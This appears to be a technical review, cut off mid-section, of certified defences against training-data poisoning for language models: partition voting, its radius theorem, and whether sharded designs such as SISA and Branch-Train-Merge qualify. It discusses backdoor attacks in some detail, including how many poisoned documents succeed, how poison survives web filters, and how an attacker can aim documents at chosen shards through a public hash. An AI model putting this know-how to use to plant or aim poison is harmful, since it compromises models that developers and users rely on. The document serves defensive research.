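# Poisoning certificates from language models trained on separate parts of the data

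## How separate training and voting yield a poisoning guarantee

A poisoning certificate is a proof that a given output of a machine-learning model would stay the same, or would avoid a given harm, even if an attacker had made up to a stated number of changes to the training data. The standard way to obtain one is to divide the training data into disjoint parts, train a separate model on each part and count the models' votes. Some developers of language models already train on separate parts of the data, but they do so to reduce communication between computers, to let data owners opt out, or to make deletion easier. It is an open question whether models built for those purposes could also provide poisoning certificates. No known language model pretrained from scratch on divided data does so.

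Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict how text continues, using an enormous corpus that developers scrape mostly from the public web. Further training on smaller, more carefully chosen data then teaches it to follow instructions or use tools. Almost anyone can try to get text into a pretraining corpus by publishing a web page. In data poisoning, an attacker adds, removes or changes training data so that the finished model misbehaves. If the misbehaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, it is called a backdoor, and ordinary testing will probably miss it.

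Clean training afterwards does not reliably remove a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one in the pretraining data of small language models, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived, and the agents ran the attacker's command when the trigger appeared. An attacker also needs little text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

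A certificate bounds what any poison could do, including poison that nobody has thought of yet. Filtering out poison, by contrast, requires guessing what it looks like, and Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that heuristic defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

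Most of this work uses Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), a method Levine and Feizi (2020) devised for image classifiers. DPA first assigns every training sample to one of k disjoint parts, called shards, by a fixed rule that depends only on that sample. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k. Such a simple rule is enough because its main purpose is to keep samples from affecting one another's placement, though having shards of roughly equal size also helps. If the developer instead assigned samples to shards in rotation, inserting one image at the start would move every later image to a different shard and change the training data of every model.

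The developer then trains one model on each shard. Language-model researchers call such a model an expert, though it need not specialise in anything. To classify a new input, the ensemble runs all k experts on it and returns the answer with the most votes. Ties also need a fixed rule, so DPA numbers the possible answers and picks the tied answer with the lowest number.

Training must also be repeatable, so that the same shard always produces the same expert. Neural networks normally start from random weights, and the order of the training data affects the result, so Levine and Feizi sorted the samples within each shard and fixed the random seed.

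### The theorem and its proof

Take one input. Let a be the number of votes for the winning answer. For each rival answer, let b be its number of votes, and let t be 1 if a tie with the winner would go to the rival and 0 if it would go to the winner. Let m be the largest value of b + t among the rivals. The certified radius for this input is

r = ⌊(a − m) / 2⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The theorem says that if the training set had differed from the actual one by any r insertions and deletions, or fewer, the ensemble would still have given this input the same answer.

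If another training set differs from the actual one by at most r samples, at most r shards have different contents, because each sample belongs to exactly one shard and adding or removing it does not move any other sample. Training is repeatable, so an expert whose shard is unchanged is the same as before and casts the same vote. At most r votes therefore change. At worst, a changed vote moves from the winner to a rival, which takes one from a and adds one to b, so the gap between them closes by at most 2r in all. By the definition of r, the winner led every rival by at least 2r + t, so it still leads by at least t. This means that it is either strictly ahead of each rival or level with one that loses the tie.

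The argument holds for any kind of network and any poisoned text because it assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned sample in a shard gives the attacker complete control of that expert's vote.

Replacing a sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. Each sample's shard depends on its content, so the edited version may land in a different shard from the original, which changes the training data of two experts. Sometimes both versions fall in the same shard and only one vote is at risk, but the replacement still counts as two changes in the theorem. A radius of nine therefore covers nine insertions or four replacements (eight changes).

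The operator's training set need not be clean, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) stress in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* when they restate the rule for language models. The operator computes the radius from the votes of experts that may already be poisoned, but the number of changes separating two data sets is the same in either direction. If the operator's data contain at most r poisoned insertions, the clean data are within r changes of them, so the theorem guarantees that experts trained on the clean data would have elected the same answer.

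### Twenty shards, and why tolerance is expensive

Suppose 20 experts vote on an input, with 12 votes for answer A, 6 for B and 2 for C, and ties go against A. Then m is 7, and half of 12 − 7 rounds down to 2, so A is certified against two changes. Two changes can move two votes from A to B, but A still wins 10 to 8. A third change can make it 9 to 9, and B wins the tie. If ties went to A, the radius would be 3. Ghitu and Wicker use the cautious form throughout, in which a lead of at least 2r + 1 votes certifies r changes however ties are broken.

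An attacker who specifically wants answer C needs more changes, at least five. The distinction between preventing any change in the output and preventing one specified bad output hardly matters for a classifier with ten labels, but it is important when the output is text.

The formula also sets a minimum number of shards. The radius is largest when the vote is unanimous, so that a equals k and every rival has zero votes. If ties go against the winner, that radius is (k − 1)/2, rounded down, so a developer needs at least 2r + 1 shards to tolerate r changes. With only 2r shards, r changes could produce a tie. If the tie rule favours the original winner, 2r shards are enough, which is why Levine and Feizi give k/2 as the largest possible radius.

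For 250 poisoned documents, the number used in the pretraining experiments above, the formula requires at least 501 experts in perfect agreement. If only 80% of the experts agreed and the rest all backed the same rival answer, it would require 835. These figures are calculated from the theorem, and nobody has tested them by building an ensemble of pretrained language models anywhere near that size.

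They are also pessimistic, because the certificate is calculated as if one document could change an expert's vote. If each expert took around 250 documents to corrupt, as the single models in those experiments did, a real attacker would have to get that many into each shard they targeted. The theorem does not include this extra difficulty, because nobody has proved that one cleverly made document could not change a vote.

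Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured how much the worst-case assumption weakens the guarantee in a narrower setting, where the attacker can change only the labels on training images. They calculated how many flipped labels each model could withstand before its vote changed, then combined the results. With ten shards, they certified up to 26.5% more label flips, in the median, than the ordinary method did with a thousand. Their main calculation relies on idealised, infinitely wide networks. The result also does not apply directly to language models, because someone who publishes web pages controls whole documents. Still, it suggests that the standard proof needs so many shards partly because it does not account for how much poisoning each model can withstand.

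### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They measured the median certified radius, which is the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Training images | Shards | Accuracy of a single expert | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certified radius |
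|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

With 3,000 shards of digit images, each expert was trained on about 20 images and was wrong half the time. The ensemble was still right on 93.36% of the test set, and for at least half of the test images no set of 500 insertions could have changed its answer. On CIFAR-10, the same method certified half of the images against only nine insertions. Increasing the number of shards from 50 to 250 raised the maximum possible radius fivefold, but it weakened the experts so much that the winning margins shrank and the median radius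 fell from nine to five. At 1,000 shards, the ensemble got most images wrong, so there was no median radius to report.

How many shards a task allows depends on how little data an expert needs to be accurate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if the most efficient learner needs n clean samples to answer accurately, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned samples in a training set of size N. The paper proves this for several simplified problems, but not in general. If the conjecture is right, voting is close to the best possible defence, up to a constant factor, and most of the remaining gains must come from experts that need less data. In the paper's experiments, better data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic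 signs, with no loss of accuracy.

Refinements to the voting itself have brought smaller gains. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduced Finite Aggregation, which uses each sample to train several experts in a controlled pattern. It raised the share of certified test images by at most 4.77 percentage points. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested a larger dataset of 1.28 million shrunken ImageNet photographs, but divided them among at most 16 experts, which can never certify more than eight changes. In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still described partition voting as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

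### What a certificate leaves open

A certified answer can be wrong. If the input in the 20-expert example asked for the capital of Australia, with A standing for Sydney and B for Canberra, the verdict would be false but the radius would still be two, so two changes to the data could not have altered it. If a mistake is common across the web, the experts may well agree on it, and their agreement produces a large radius. Levine and Feizi had the correct labels for their test images, so they could count only those that were both certified and right. A deployed system usually has no correct labels to check its answers against.

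The certificate also applies only to one input, exactly as written. If the prompt is reworded, the experts vote again and may reach a different answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks that manipulate a model's input at the time of use separately from poisoning, and DPA offers no protection against them. This also limits the guarantee against backdoors. An operator can certify the answer to an input that contains a trigger, and within the radius that answer will match the one unpoisoned experts would have given. As Wang and Feizi point out, this helps only if the trigger would have failed against those unpoisoned experts. The certificate does not protect against text that fools models trained on clean data.

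The theorem covers only changes to the training data, not tampering with the training code or the finished weights. Each answer also has its own radius, so an attacker who can't poison enough data to change one answer may still be able to change another that the experts decided by a single vote.

Within those limits, the guarantee is unusually strong for machine learning, but it depends entirely on keeping the experts separate. Even a small leak of information between shards can invalidate it. The image-recognition code that Levine and Feizi adapted scaled its inputs using constants computed from the whole training set, so they had to recompute those constants for each shard. Otherwise, one inserted image could have slightly changed every expert, and the first step of the proof would have failed.

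One variant did allow sharing, for attackers who can alter only labels. Its experts used image features learned from the entire unlabelled collection, which such an attacker cannot change. At 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy rose from 44.52% to 89.02%, and the prediction for the median image withstood 392 flipped labels. A shared starting point can evidently compensate for experts having very little data of their own, provided that the attacker cannot alter it.

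Language models assembled from separately trained parts already exist, and many of them have a common starting point too. Do they qualify?

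## Choosing the unit of poison and assigning it to shards

The operator must first choose which unit of poison the certificate should count. Levine and Feizi counted images, but their proof works for any unit that belongs to exactly one shard and can be changed without altering any other unit or moving it to another shard. For text, the operator could count documents, their sources (websites or code repositories) or the contributors who supplied them.

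In each case the operator can assign shards much as Levine and Feizi did, but with a hash instead of the pixel sum. A hash is a function that turns any string of text into an effectively arbitrary number. A radius of 10 requires at least 21 shards whatever the unit, but the attacks it rules out differ greatly from one unit to another.

| Unit | What the attacker must control | What the operator hashes | What a radius of 10 covers |
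|---|---|---|---|
| Document | A text that ends up in the corpus | The text | Ten documents added or removed, or five rewritten |
| Source | A website or repository, or a way to post on it | The domain or repository name | Any change to everything on ten sites or repositories |
| Contributor | A data owner's account or whole collection | An identifier fixed at registration | Ten owners who supply whatever they like |

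A rewritten document still counts as two changes, but a website that rewrites every page counts as one because it keeps its name and therefore its shard. An operator could get the same benefit for single documents by hashing each page's web address instead of its text.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

The best evidence on documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, which is the source of the 250-document figure. They trained 72 models from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger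 appeared.

The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the models' output. A rise of more than 50 meant that the output had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned samples to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen and very little on their share of the data.

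Both behaviours are simple, and the researchers chose them partly because they could measure them during pretraining. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and in their tests the pretraining attacks no longer worked after the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

No exact replication at this scale is known. The closest follow-up, a command-line experiment by Hu and colleagues, suggests that harder behaviours need much more poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, their model of 4 billion parameters issued the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts containing a rare trigger, even though they counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. That result came from a single run, and another run with 20 times as much poison had a slightly lower success rate, so the exact figure means little. With about 500,000 poisoned documents,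 the average rose to 10.5%. The same amount of poison worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name.

So 250 is the right order of magnitude for one simple backdoor, but no single number holds for all backdoors. A count also doesn't suit every kind of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how poison worsens a model's predictions on clean text, and treats the damage as a power of the poison's share of the training data.

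### Getting poison past the filters

In these experiments the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, but an outside attacker first has to get it through a crawler and several filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chances that poison gets through when it is posted in comments on other people's web pages.

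Researchers sampled pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open pretraining corpora, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the saved pages with poison, then processed the pages as the developers of Dolma 3, an open corpus, had done. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that trying to poison a random page puts a poisoned document in the corpus.

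At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comments. By the same figures, an attacker who visited only pages with comments, and managed to post on every one, would need about 6,300 comments. It is uncertain how many of those pages would accept the attacker's posts. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comment systems, some 84,000 accepted comments without an account, but the researchers did not test whether those sites block bots. They also examined only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

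Developers increasingly have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it, which removes some kinds of poison much more often than others. When Graf and colleagues tried this, 1.2% of documents poisoned with gibberish kept their poison, compared with 65.3% of those containing a claim that one company was better than another. Rewriting would therefore probably stop the 250-document gibberish attack but not a campaign written in ordinary sentences.

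Poison that gets through the filters may also lose its influence later. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poison making up 0.1% of the training tokens raised the preference for the attacker's favoured company by 19 percentage points, but the increase was only 2.6 points after clean instruction training. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted lasted much better.

### From 250 documents to 62,750

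Certifying against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 501 shards. That minimum rises to 5,001 for 2,500 documents, and to more than a million for the 500,000 that Hu and colleagues used in their main experiments. Using the document as the unit of poison therefore looks hopeless against a large campaign.

But these minimums assume that one document is enough to corrupt an expert. If each of 501 experts took about 250 documents to corrupt, an attacker would need 251 × 250 = 62,750 documents to corrupt a majority, even if they could choose the shard for each one. At the survival rates above, that means about 1.6 million successful comments instead of 6,300.

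This figure is an unproven extrapolation. It assumes that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the training data. Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data. If that were true, each shard would need only 1/501 of the poison required for the whole corpus, and a majority of shards would need about half. Splitting the data would then reduce the amount of poison needed for a well-aimed attack.

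One reason to be careful with the extrapolation is the size of the shards. Dividing even the largest training set that Souly and colleagues tested, 260 billion tokens, among 501 experts leaves each with about 519 million, less than a tenth of their smallest set. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would still be the right number for a shard that small.

The other is that someone may find a more efficient poison than random gibberish. The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues suggests that one may exist. If the conjecture is true, and the shards are as small as the task allows, the number of poisoned documents that any defence can tolerate is roughly proportional to the number of shards. The constant of proportionality could be large, so this doesn't rule out 62,750, but it is a reason not to treat the whole gap between 250 and 62,750 as a safety margin.

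### An attacker who can choose the shard

If the hash is public, an attacker can easily choose a document's shard by computing where the document will go and changing words until it lands in the target shard. With 501 shards, this takes 501 attempts on average, which is a trivial amount of computing. The pixel sum that Levine and Feizi used for images is even easier to exploit, because making one pixel slightly brighter moves the image to the next shard.

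The certificate still holds, because the theorem already assumes that every poisoned document lands where it does the most damage. But aiming the documents lets the attacker get around any extra protection that may exist beyond the certified radius. With 10,000 documents and the same 501 shards, random scattering would put about 20 documents in each shard, far below the 100 that failed in the pretraining experiments. An attacker who aimed them could instead put 250 in each of 40 shards. If the 40 experts trained on those shards had all voted for the winner, the attacker could overturn a lead of almost 80 votes.

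As a simple remedy, the operator can mix a secret key into the hash so that nobody else can predict a document's shard. The proof requires a fixed rule, but the rule can be secret, and the certified radius still holds if the key leaks. Once the corpus is final, the operator could publish the key so that outsiders can check the assignment.

Someone who posts comments has less control over which shard a page goes to, because the hash covers the whole extracted page and a later comment by a stranger would probably send it to another shard. If the operator hashed web addresses instead, an attacker would know the hashed text in advance, so the operator would have more need of a secret key.

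### Copied and syndicated text

Exact copies of a document always go to the same shard, but copies on the web are rarely exact. Hundreds of newspapers may print the same agency story, each with its own headline and page layout, so each version has a different hash and is assigned as a separate document. Someone who tampers with the story before the agency sends it out can therefore poison hundreds of documents at once. Three hundred slightly different copies, assigned at random, would reach about 226 of 501 shards. One copy per shard would probably do little harm in practice, but the certificate has to count every shard that receives a copy.

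Removing duplicates across the whole corpus may not help. Graf and colleagues included a filter that removed duplicate documents, and it did not change how much poison survived. This is understandable, since two pages with the same comment are still different documents.

Grouping similar documents into one shard, rather than only identical ones, breaks the proof, which requires each document's shard to depend on that document alone. If two groups of similar articles are in different shards, an attacker can add one document that resembles both. The software then merges the groups and moves all the articles in one of them, so a single insertion changes at least two experts. Deleting near-duplicates separately within each shard is safe, but deleting them across the whole corpus causes the same problem, because a new document in one shard may lead the software to delete an old one from another.

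A better option is a fingerprint that the operator computes from each document alone and that is usually the same for similar texts. The proof still holds, and lightly edited copies mostly end up in the same shard. The fingerprint would do little against a campaign like the one Hu and colleagues built, because those documents share an instruction but very little wording. They had a language model write about the same trigger across 20 technical domains, with 500 topics in each and up to 50 styles, including changelogs, forum answers and manual pages.

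### Does counting websites help?

Assigning all of a site's pages to the same shard helps a great deal against an attacker who owns the site. The site counts as one source whether it has 250 poisoned pages or 250,000, and 21 shards can be enough to tolerate ten such sites.

It would also help against attackers who buy expired domains. Some datasets are only lists of links, and when a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put new content at the old addresses. According to a survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), this attack could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for around $60. Sixty dollars doesn't buy many domains, so a certificate that counted sources would probably treat the attack as a few changes.

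The advantage of grouping pages by website disappears when the attacker poisons pages through comments, because the 250 poisoned pages may belong to 250 different websites whose owners have done nothing wrong. The operator then needs 501 shards again. An attacker can also multiply sources by registering new domains and, if the hash is public, can choose names that fall in the desired shards.

Large platforms where anyone can post, such as Wikipedia, are a harder case. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. If the operator counts the whole platform as one source, all the attackers on it together use up one unit of the radius. With a radius of ten, the operator can assume that Wikipedia is poisoned and still have nine units left. The drawback is that only one expert learns from the platform. This may be tolerable for Wikipedia, which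 supplies just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But a code-hosting site might hold most of the code in a corpus, and one expert can't win a vote about code by itself.

The operator could instead count each repository or user page as a separate source. This spreads the platform's data across the shards, but an attacker can then create as many sources as the platform allows. A certificate that covers up to ten poisoned repositories offers little protection if one person can open 250 in an afternoon.

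Counting sources works best when a site's owner controls everything the crawler takes from it. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, or filtering them separately. Removing comments would make each website a more meaningful unit, because an attacker would have to own or break into the site to poison it, but neither measure is a certificate in itself.

### Data owners who may be entirely malicious

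Certificates that count contributors already exist for federated learning, where many phones or organisations, called clients, train a model together without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it on its own data and returns the changes, and the server combines them. A malicious client can falsify both its data and the changes it returns. Under the usual averaging rule, one such client can take control of the model.

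Certificates that count poisoned documents are little use in federated learning, because one client can poison any number of its own samples. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the clients into groups. The server assigns each client to a group by hashing its user ID, each group trains its own model, and the models vote. The radius formula is the same as in Deep Partition Aggregation, but the radius is measured in malicious clients instead of changed images. A client can't switch groups, because its ID stays the same after registration.

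In a test with handwritten digits, 1,000 clients were divided into 500 groups. Even if 100 of the clients were malicious, the ensemble would provably classify 81% of the test images correctly. For a single model trained by all the clients, the guaranteed accuracy was zero with just one malicious client.

They also tested next-word prediction on posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The networks were small and older in design, but this is the test closest to language modelling. Users wrote an average of 247 posts each, so a radius of ten users covers about 2,470 posts. The certificate would still hold if those ten users had written a million posts. With 500 groups, however, no certificate could cover more than 250 users, or 0.3% of the total.

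An earlier version of the method drew groups at random, so one client could belong to several. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, trained 500 models on random sets of ten clients and certified 88% of the digit images against 20 malicious clients out of 1,000. At those numbers, about 18% of all possible sets contain at least one malicious client. In the worst case, each affected model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, so the winning label needs a lead of about 37 percentage points.

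Training a model on every possible set is infeasible, so the method estimates the lead from a sample, and its certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The method also needs many models. When Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches with only 15 or 20 groups, random grouping could not certify an answer against even one malicious client, while fixed groups could. A language-model developer who can train only a few dozen experts would want fixed groups.

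Contributors are a useful unit only if they are hard to fake. Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker with one powerful computer can simulate many smartphones. This unit is better suited to data that a developer obtains under contract from publishers, hospitals or companies, where each new contributor has to pass a check, than to text on the public web, most of which has no registered contributor.

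Even a contract doesn't make contributors independent. A newspaper may license its archive in good faith with poisoned comments still in it, and that newspaper then counts as malicious under the certificate. If 40 newspapers print the same doctored agency story, one attacker's work counts as 40 malicious contributors.

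## How existing designs split training and what their experts still share

The certificate requires that each document be assigned to one shard and influence no expert except the one trained on that shard. Language models built from separately trained parts meet the second requirement to very different degrees, and a small change to the radius formula makes it possible to compare them.

Let d be the largest number of experts that one changed document can affect. Then r changed documents can affect up to dr experts, and the winner's lead can shrink by up to 2dr votes. As before, a is the winner's vote count and m is the strongest rival's, plus one if that rival would win a tie. The radius becomes

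r = ⌊(a − m) / 2d⌋

In Deep Partition Aggregation, each document can affect only one expert, so d is 1. If every document could affect two experts, the radius would be about half as large. Wang and colleagues accept this kind of overlap in Finite Aggregation. If one document can affect every expert, however slightly, d equals k, and even a unanimous vote gives no certificate.

### Removing a source and withstanding it

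The design closest to Deep Partition Aggregation comes from machine unlearning, the study of how to make a trained model forget particular training data, usually because someone has a legal right to have it erased. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed the design, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training, in *Machine Unlearning*.

As in Deep Partition Aggregation, the operator trains a separate model on each shard, but also divides each shard into slices. The operator trains on the first slice, then adds the others one at a time, saving a copy of the model after each. Only one model has seen any given sample, so to delete a sample, the operator goes back to that model's last copy saved before the sample's slice was added and retrains from there without the sample. The models answer queries together, most simply by majority vote.

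Bourtoule and colleagues divided a dataset of purchases into 20 shards of 50 slices each. They handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times faster than by retraining from scratch and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet photographs, the method was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting every model from one already trained on a related task reduced the accuracy loss to about two points, but all the models then shared that starting point.

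Their test of successful unlearning is strict. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models. Unlearning succeeds if every possible model is as likely as it would have been without the deleted data. Retraining passes this test. Approximate methods, which save computation by adjusting the finished model, generally don't. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tried to recover deleted knowledge from image classifiers, and two of the three approximate methods they tested behaved quite differently from retraining.

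A deletion guarantee of this kind is stronger than a defence against poisoning in that it removes every trace of the data, and Bourtoule and colleagues set poisoning aside partly for that reason. But deletion begins with a request that identifies the data, so a poisoned expert stays in the ensemble until someone finds the poison.

Suppose ten experts train in complete isolation, and the operator always uses the most confident expert's answer. Removing an expert also removes all influence of its data, so the deletion guarantee is perfect. But an attacker who poisons one shard can make the expert trained on it extremely confident whenever a trigger appears. That expert's output alone then determines the answer, so the certified radius is zero.

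A certificate also does not delete what the experts learned from a document. If an answer has a radius of five, removing any five documents from the training data would not have changed it, but an expert may still have memorised those documents and could repeat them in response to another prompt.

With plurality voting, robustness to removing experts and robustness to poisoning them are much more closely related. Removing an expert can take one vote from the winner, while poisoning it can also give that vote to a rival, which reduces the lead as much as removing two experts who voted for the winner. If ties go against the winner and its answer survives the removal of any 2r experts, it must lead by at least 2r + 1 votes, which is the lead required for a radius of r. In the earlier example with 12 votes for A and 6 for B, A survives the removal of any five experts and is certified against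 two changes. There is no such relationship when the most confident expert decides.

SISA with plurality voting is therefore nearly a certified design, but two details need attention. One is that samples must be assigned to shards by a fixed rule, such as a hash. Bourtoule and colleagues describe a version that groups together the data users are most likely to ask to have deleted. That is safe if the grouping depends on something fixed about each sample, such as the user's country, but not if it depends on the other samples.

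Levine and Feizi required each shard to produce exactly the same expert every time, but large training runs on parallel hardware rarely repeat exactly. The counting argument still works if the random events in one shard do not depend on the data in another. If the operator retrained on clean data and every random event in the unchanged shards happened as before, those shards would produce the same experts.

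### How later versions of SISA weaken the vote

Some extensions of SISA still allow samples to be deleted but give up the isolation or voting that a certificate needs. SISA++, from *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (2025), averages the weights of the separately trained models into one network. To delete a sample, the operator retrains one model and averages again. But the final network depends on every shard, and it replaces the separate votes that a certificate would count.

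S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, estimate how samples influence a model and use the estimates to place those likely to need deletion in a few shards. After a deletion, they also train the affected expert to imitate experts from unaffected shards, which restores some of its accuracy. They describe the deletion guarantee as exact and treat the accuracy recovery as a separate approximation. Both additions are a problem for defending against poisoning. A sample's estimated influence can depend on the rest of the data, so inserting one sample may move others to different shards. And if an "unaffected" shard contains undiscovered poison, imitating its expert can spread the poison.

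Few people have tried SISA on language models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a review, calls such methods rarely practical for modern language models because they need special training pipelines and far more storage. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, add that using more shards reduces the computation needed for deletion but increases it for training and inference, and that the ensemble performs worse. Storage is less of an obstacle for a certificate. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA saves 1,000 copies of the model, but a certificate needs only the final 20, one per shard. It still requires running many models, and models trained on little data are still weak.

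According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), existing methods of this type mostly apply to further training, because pretraining is too large and complicated. Al Mahmud and colleagues describe one called Adapter Partition and Aggregation, developed for recommendation systems. It trains adapters, small modules added to an existing language model, on disjoint shards of the data. The adapters all share the same underlying language model.

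### Branch-Train-Merge and the experts' common ancestor

Developers who split pretraining have mostly wanted to reduce communication between processors. Ordinary training synchronises hundreds or thousands of processors after every update. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) showed that separate groups of processors could instead train whole language models on different kinds of text.

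Branch-Train-Merge (BTM) starts with a seed phase, in which the developer trains one model on a mixed corpus. The developer then copies it once for each domain, such as legal opinions or computer-science papers, and trains each copy further on that domain alone, independently of the others. Each copy becomes an expert, and the "merge" step only adds it to the collection. Later, the developer can combine the experts' predictions or average their weights.

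In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained eight domain experts of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The ensemble predicted text best when the seed phase took about 40–60% of the updates, though anything between 20% and 80% worked nearly as well. Even a seed phase of 10% worked much better than starting the experts from random weights.

When the seed phase takes 50% of the updates, it accounts for well over half of each expert's training. All the processors work together in the seed phase, and each expert then gets an eighth of them for the same number of updates. The seed phase therefore covers eight times as many tokens as each expert's separate training. By this calculation, about 89% of the training behind each expert is common to all eight.

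The seed also learned from the experts' eight domains. One poisoned document could have influenced the seed and, through it, every expert, so d is 8 and no answer has a certificate. For the same reason, Li and colleagues guarantee that removing an expert removes its domain only if the seed corpus excluded that domain. They add that domains may overlap. For example, a legal opinion quoted in a news article would remain after the operator removed the legal expert.

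The removal experiments are consistent with some knowledge remaining in the seed. After the relevant expert was removed, the ensemble's average perplexity on the missing domain (lower means better prediction) was 26.6 when the seed had been trained on all eight domains, and between 29.6 and 32.8 when it had been trained on a single other corpus. The quality of the seed corpora may partly explain the difference, but the first ensemble clearly retained more from the removed domain than a deletion guarantee would allow.

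### Poison that passes from one expert to the next

BTM can also add experts in several rounds, as Li and colleagues did for 64 domains. They first trained a seed model on eight domains, with 75% of the training in the seed phase, and branched it into eight experts. Each expert in the three later batches started from a weighted average of the experts in all earlier batches. The weights depended on how well each existing expert predicted the new domain.

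Starting from averages saves training time, but it makes every expert after the first eight a descendant of earlier experts. Poison in the data of one first-batch expert could reach that expert and the 56 trained after the first batch, even if the seed were clean. With d equal to 57, a unanimous vote of 64 has a radius of zero. A document in the last batch's data affects only the expert trained on it, because no other expert descends from that one.

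The influence may often be tiny. Most of the weight went to a few relevant experts, so a medical expert probably contributed little to one for computer code. But a small weight isn't zero, and there is no proof that averaging and further training remove a backdoor. A poisoned expert can also affect its own weight, because the weight depends on its predictions.

Inheritance also makes deletion incomplete, because removing a first-batch expert leaves descendants that started from weights its data helped to shape. After a single round of BTM, deleting the expert is enough if the seed training data excluded its domain, but in the 64-domain model the operator would also have to retrain every descendant.

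An operator who wants a certificate can avoid the problem by branching all 64 experts from the same trusted seed. Later experts then lose the head start they would get from earlier ones, but all the experts still train completely separately after the branch, as in BTM.

### Clusters in place of labelled domains

BTM requires a domain label for each document, which large web corpora often lack. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge (C-BTM), a version of BTM that finds the domains automatically.

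C-BTM represents each document by the words it contains, giving more weight to words that are rare in the corpus, and compresses this into 100 numbers. It then divides a sample of the documents into a chosen number of clusters of about equal size, and assigns every document in the corpus to the cluster with the nearest centre. The developer copies a seed model for each cluster and trains each copy separately on that cluster. Gururangan and colleagues used Meta's OPT models as seeds and trained up to 128 experts.

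The clustering step links the experts less than it may seem to, because only documents in the sample used to place the cluster centres can affect where other documents go. That sample contained 384,000 of the 393 million documents in C4, a cleaned web corpus, or about 0.1%. The developers kept the clusters balanced only while placing the centres, because doing so for the whole corpus would have been cumbersome. This also helps a certificate, since if every final cluster had to be the same size, a new document in a full cluster could push another document out.

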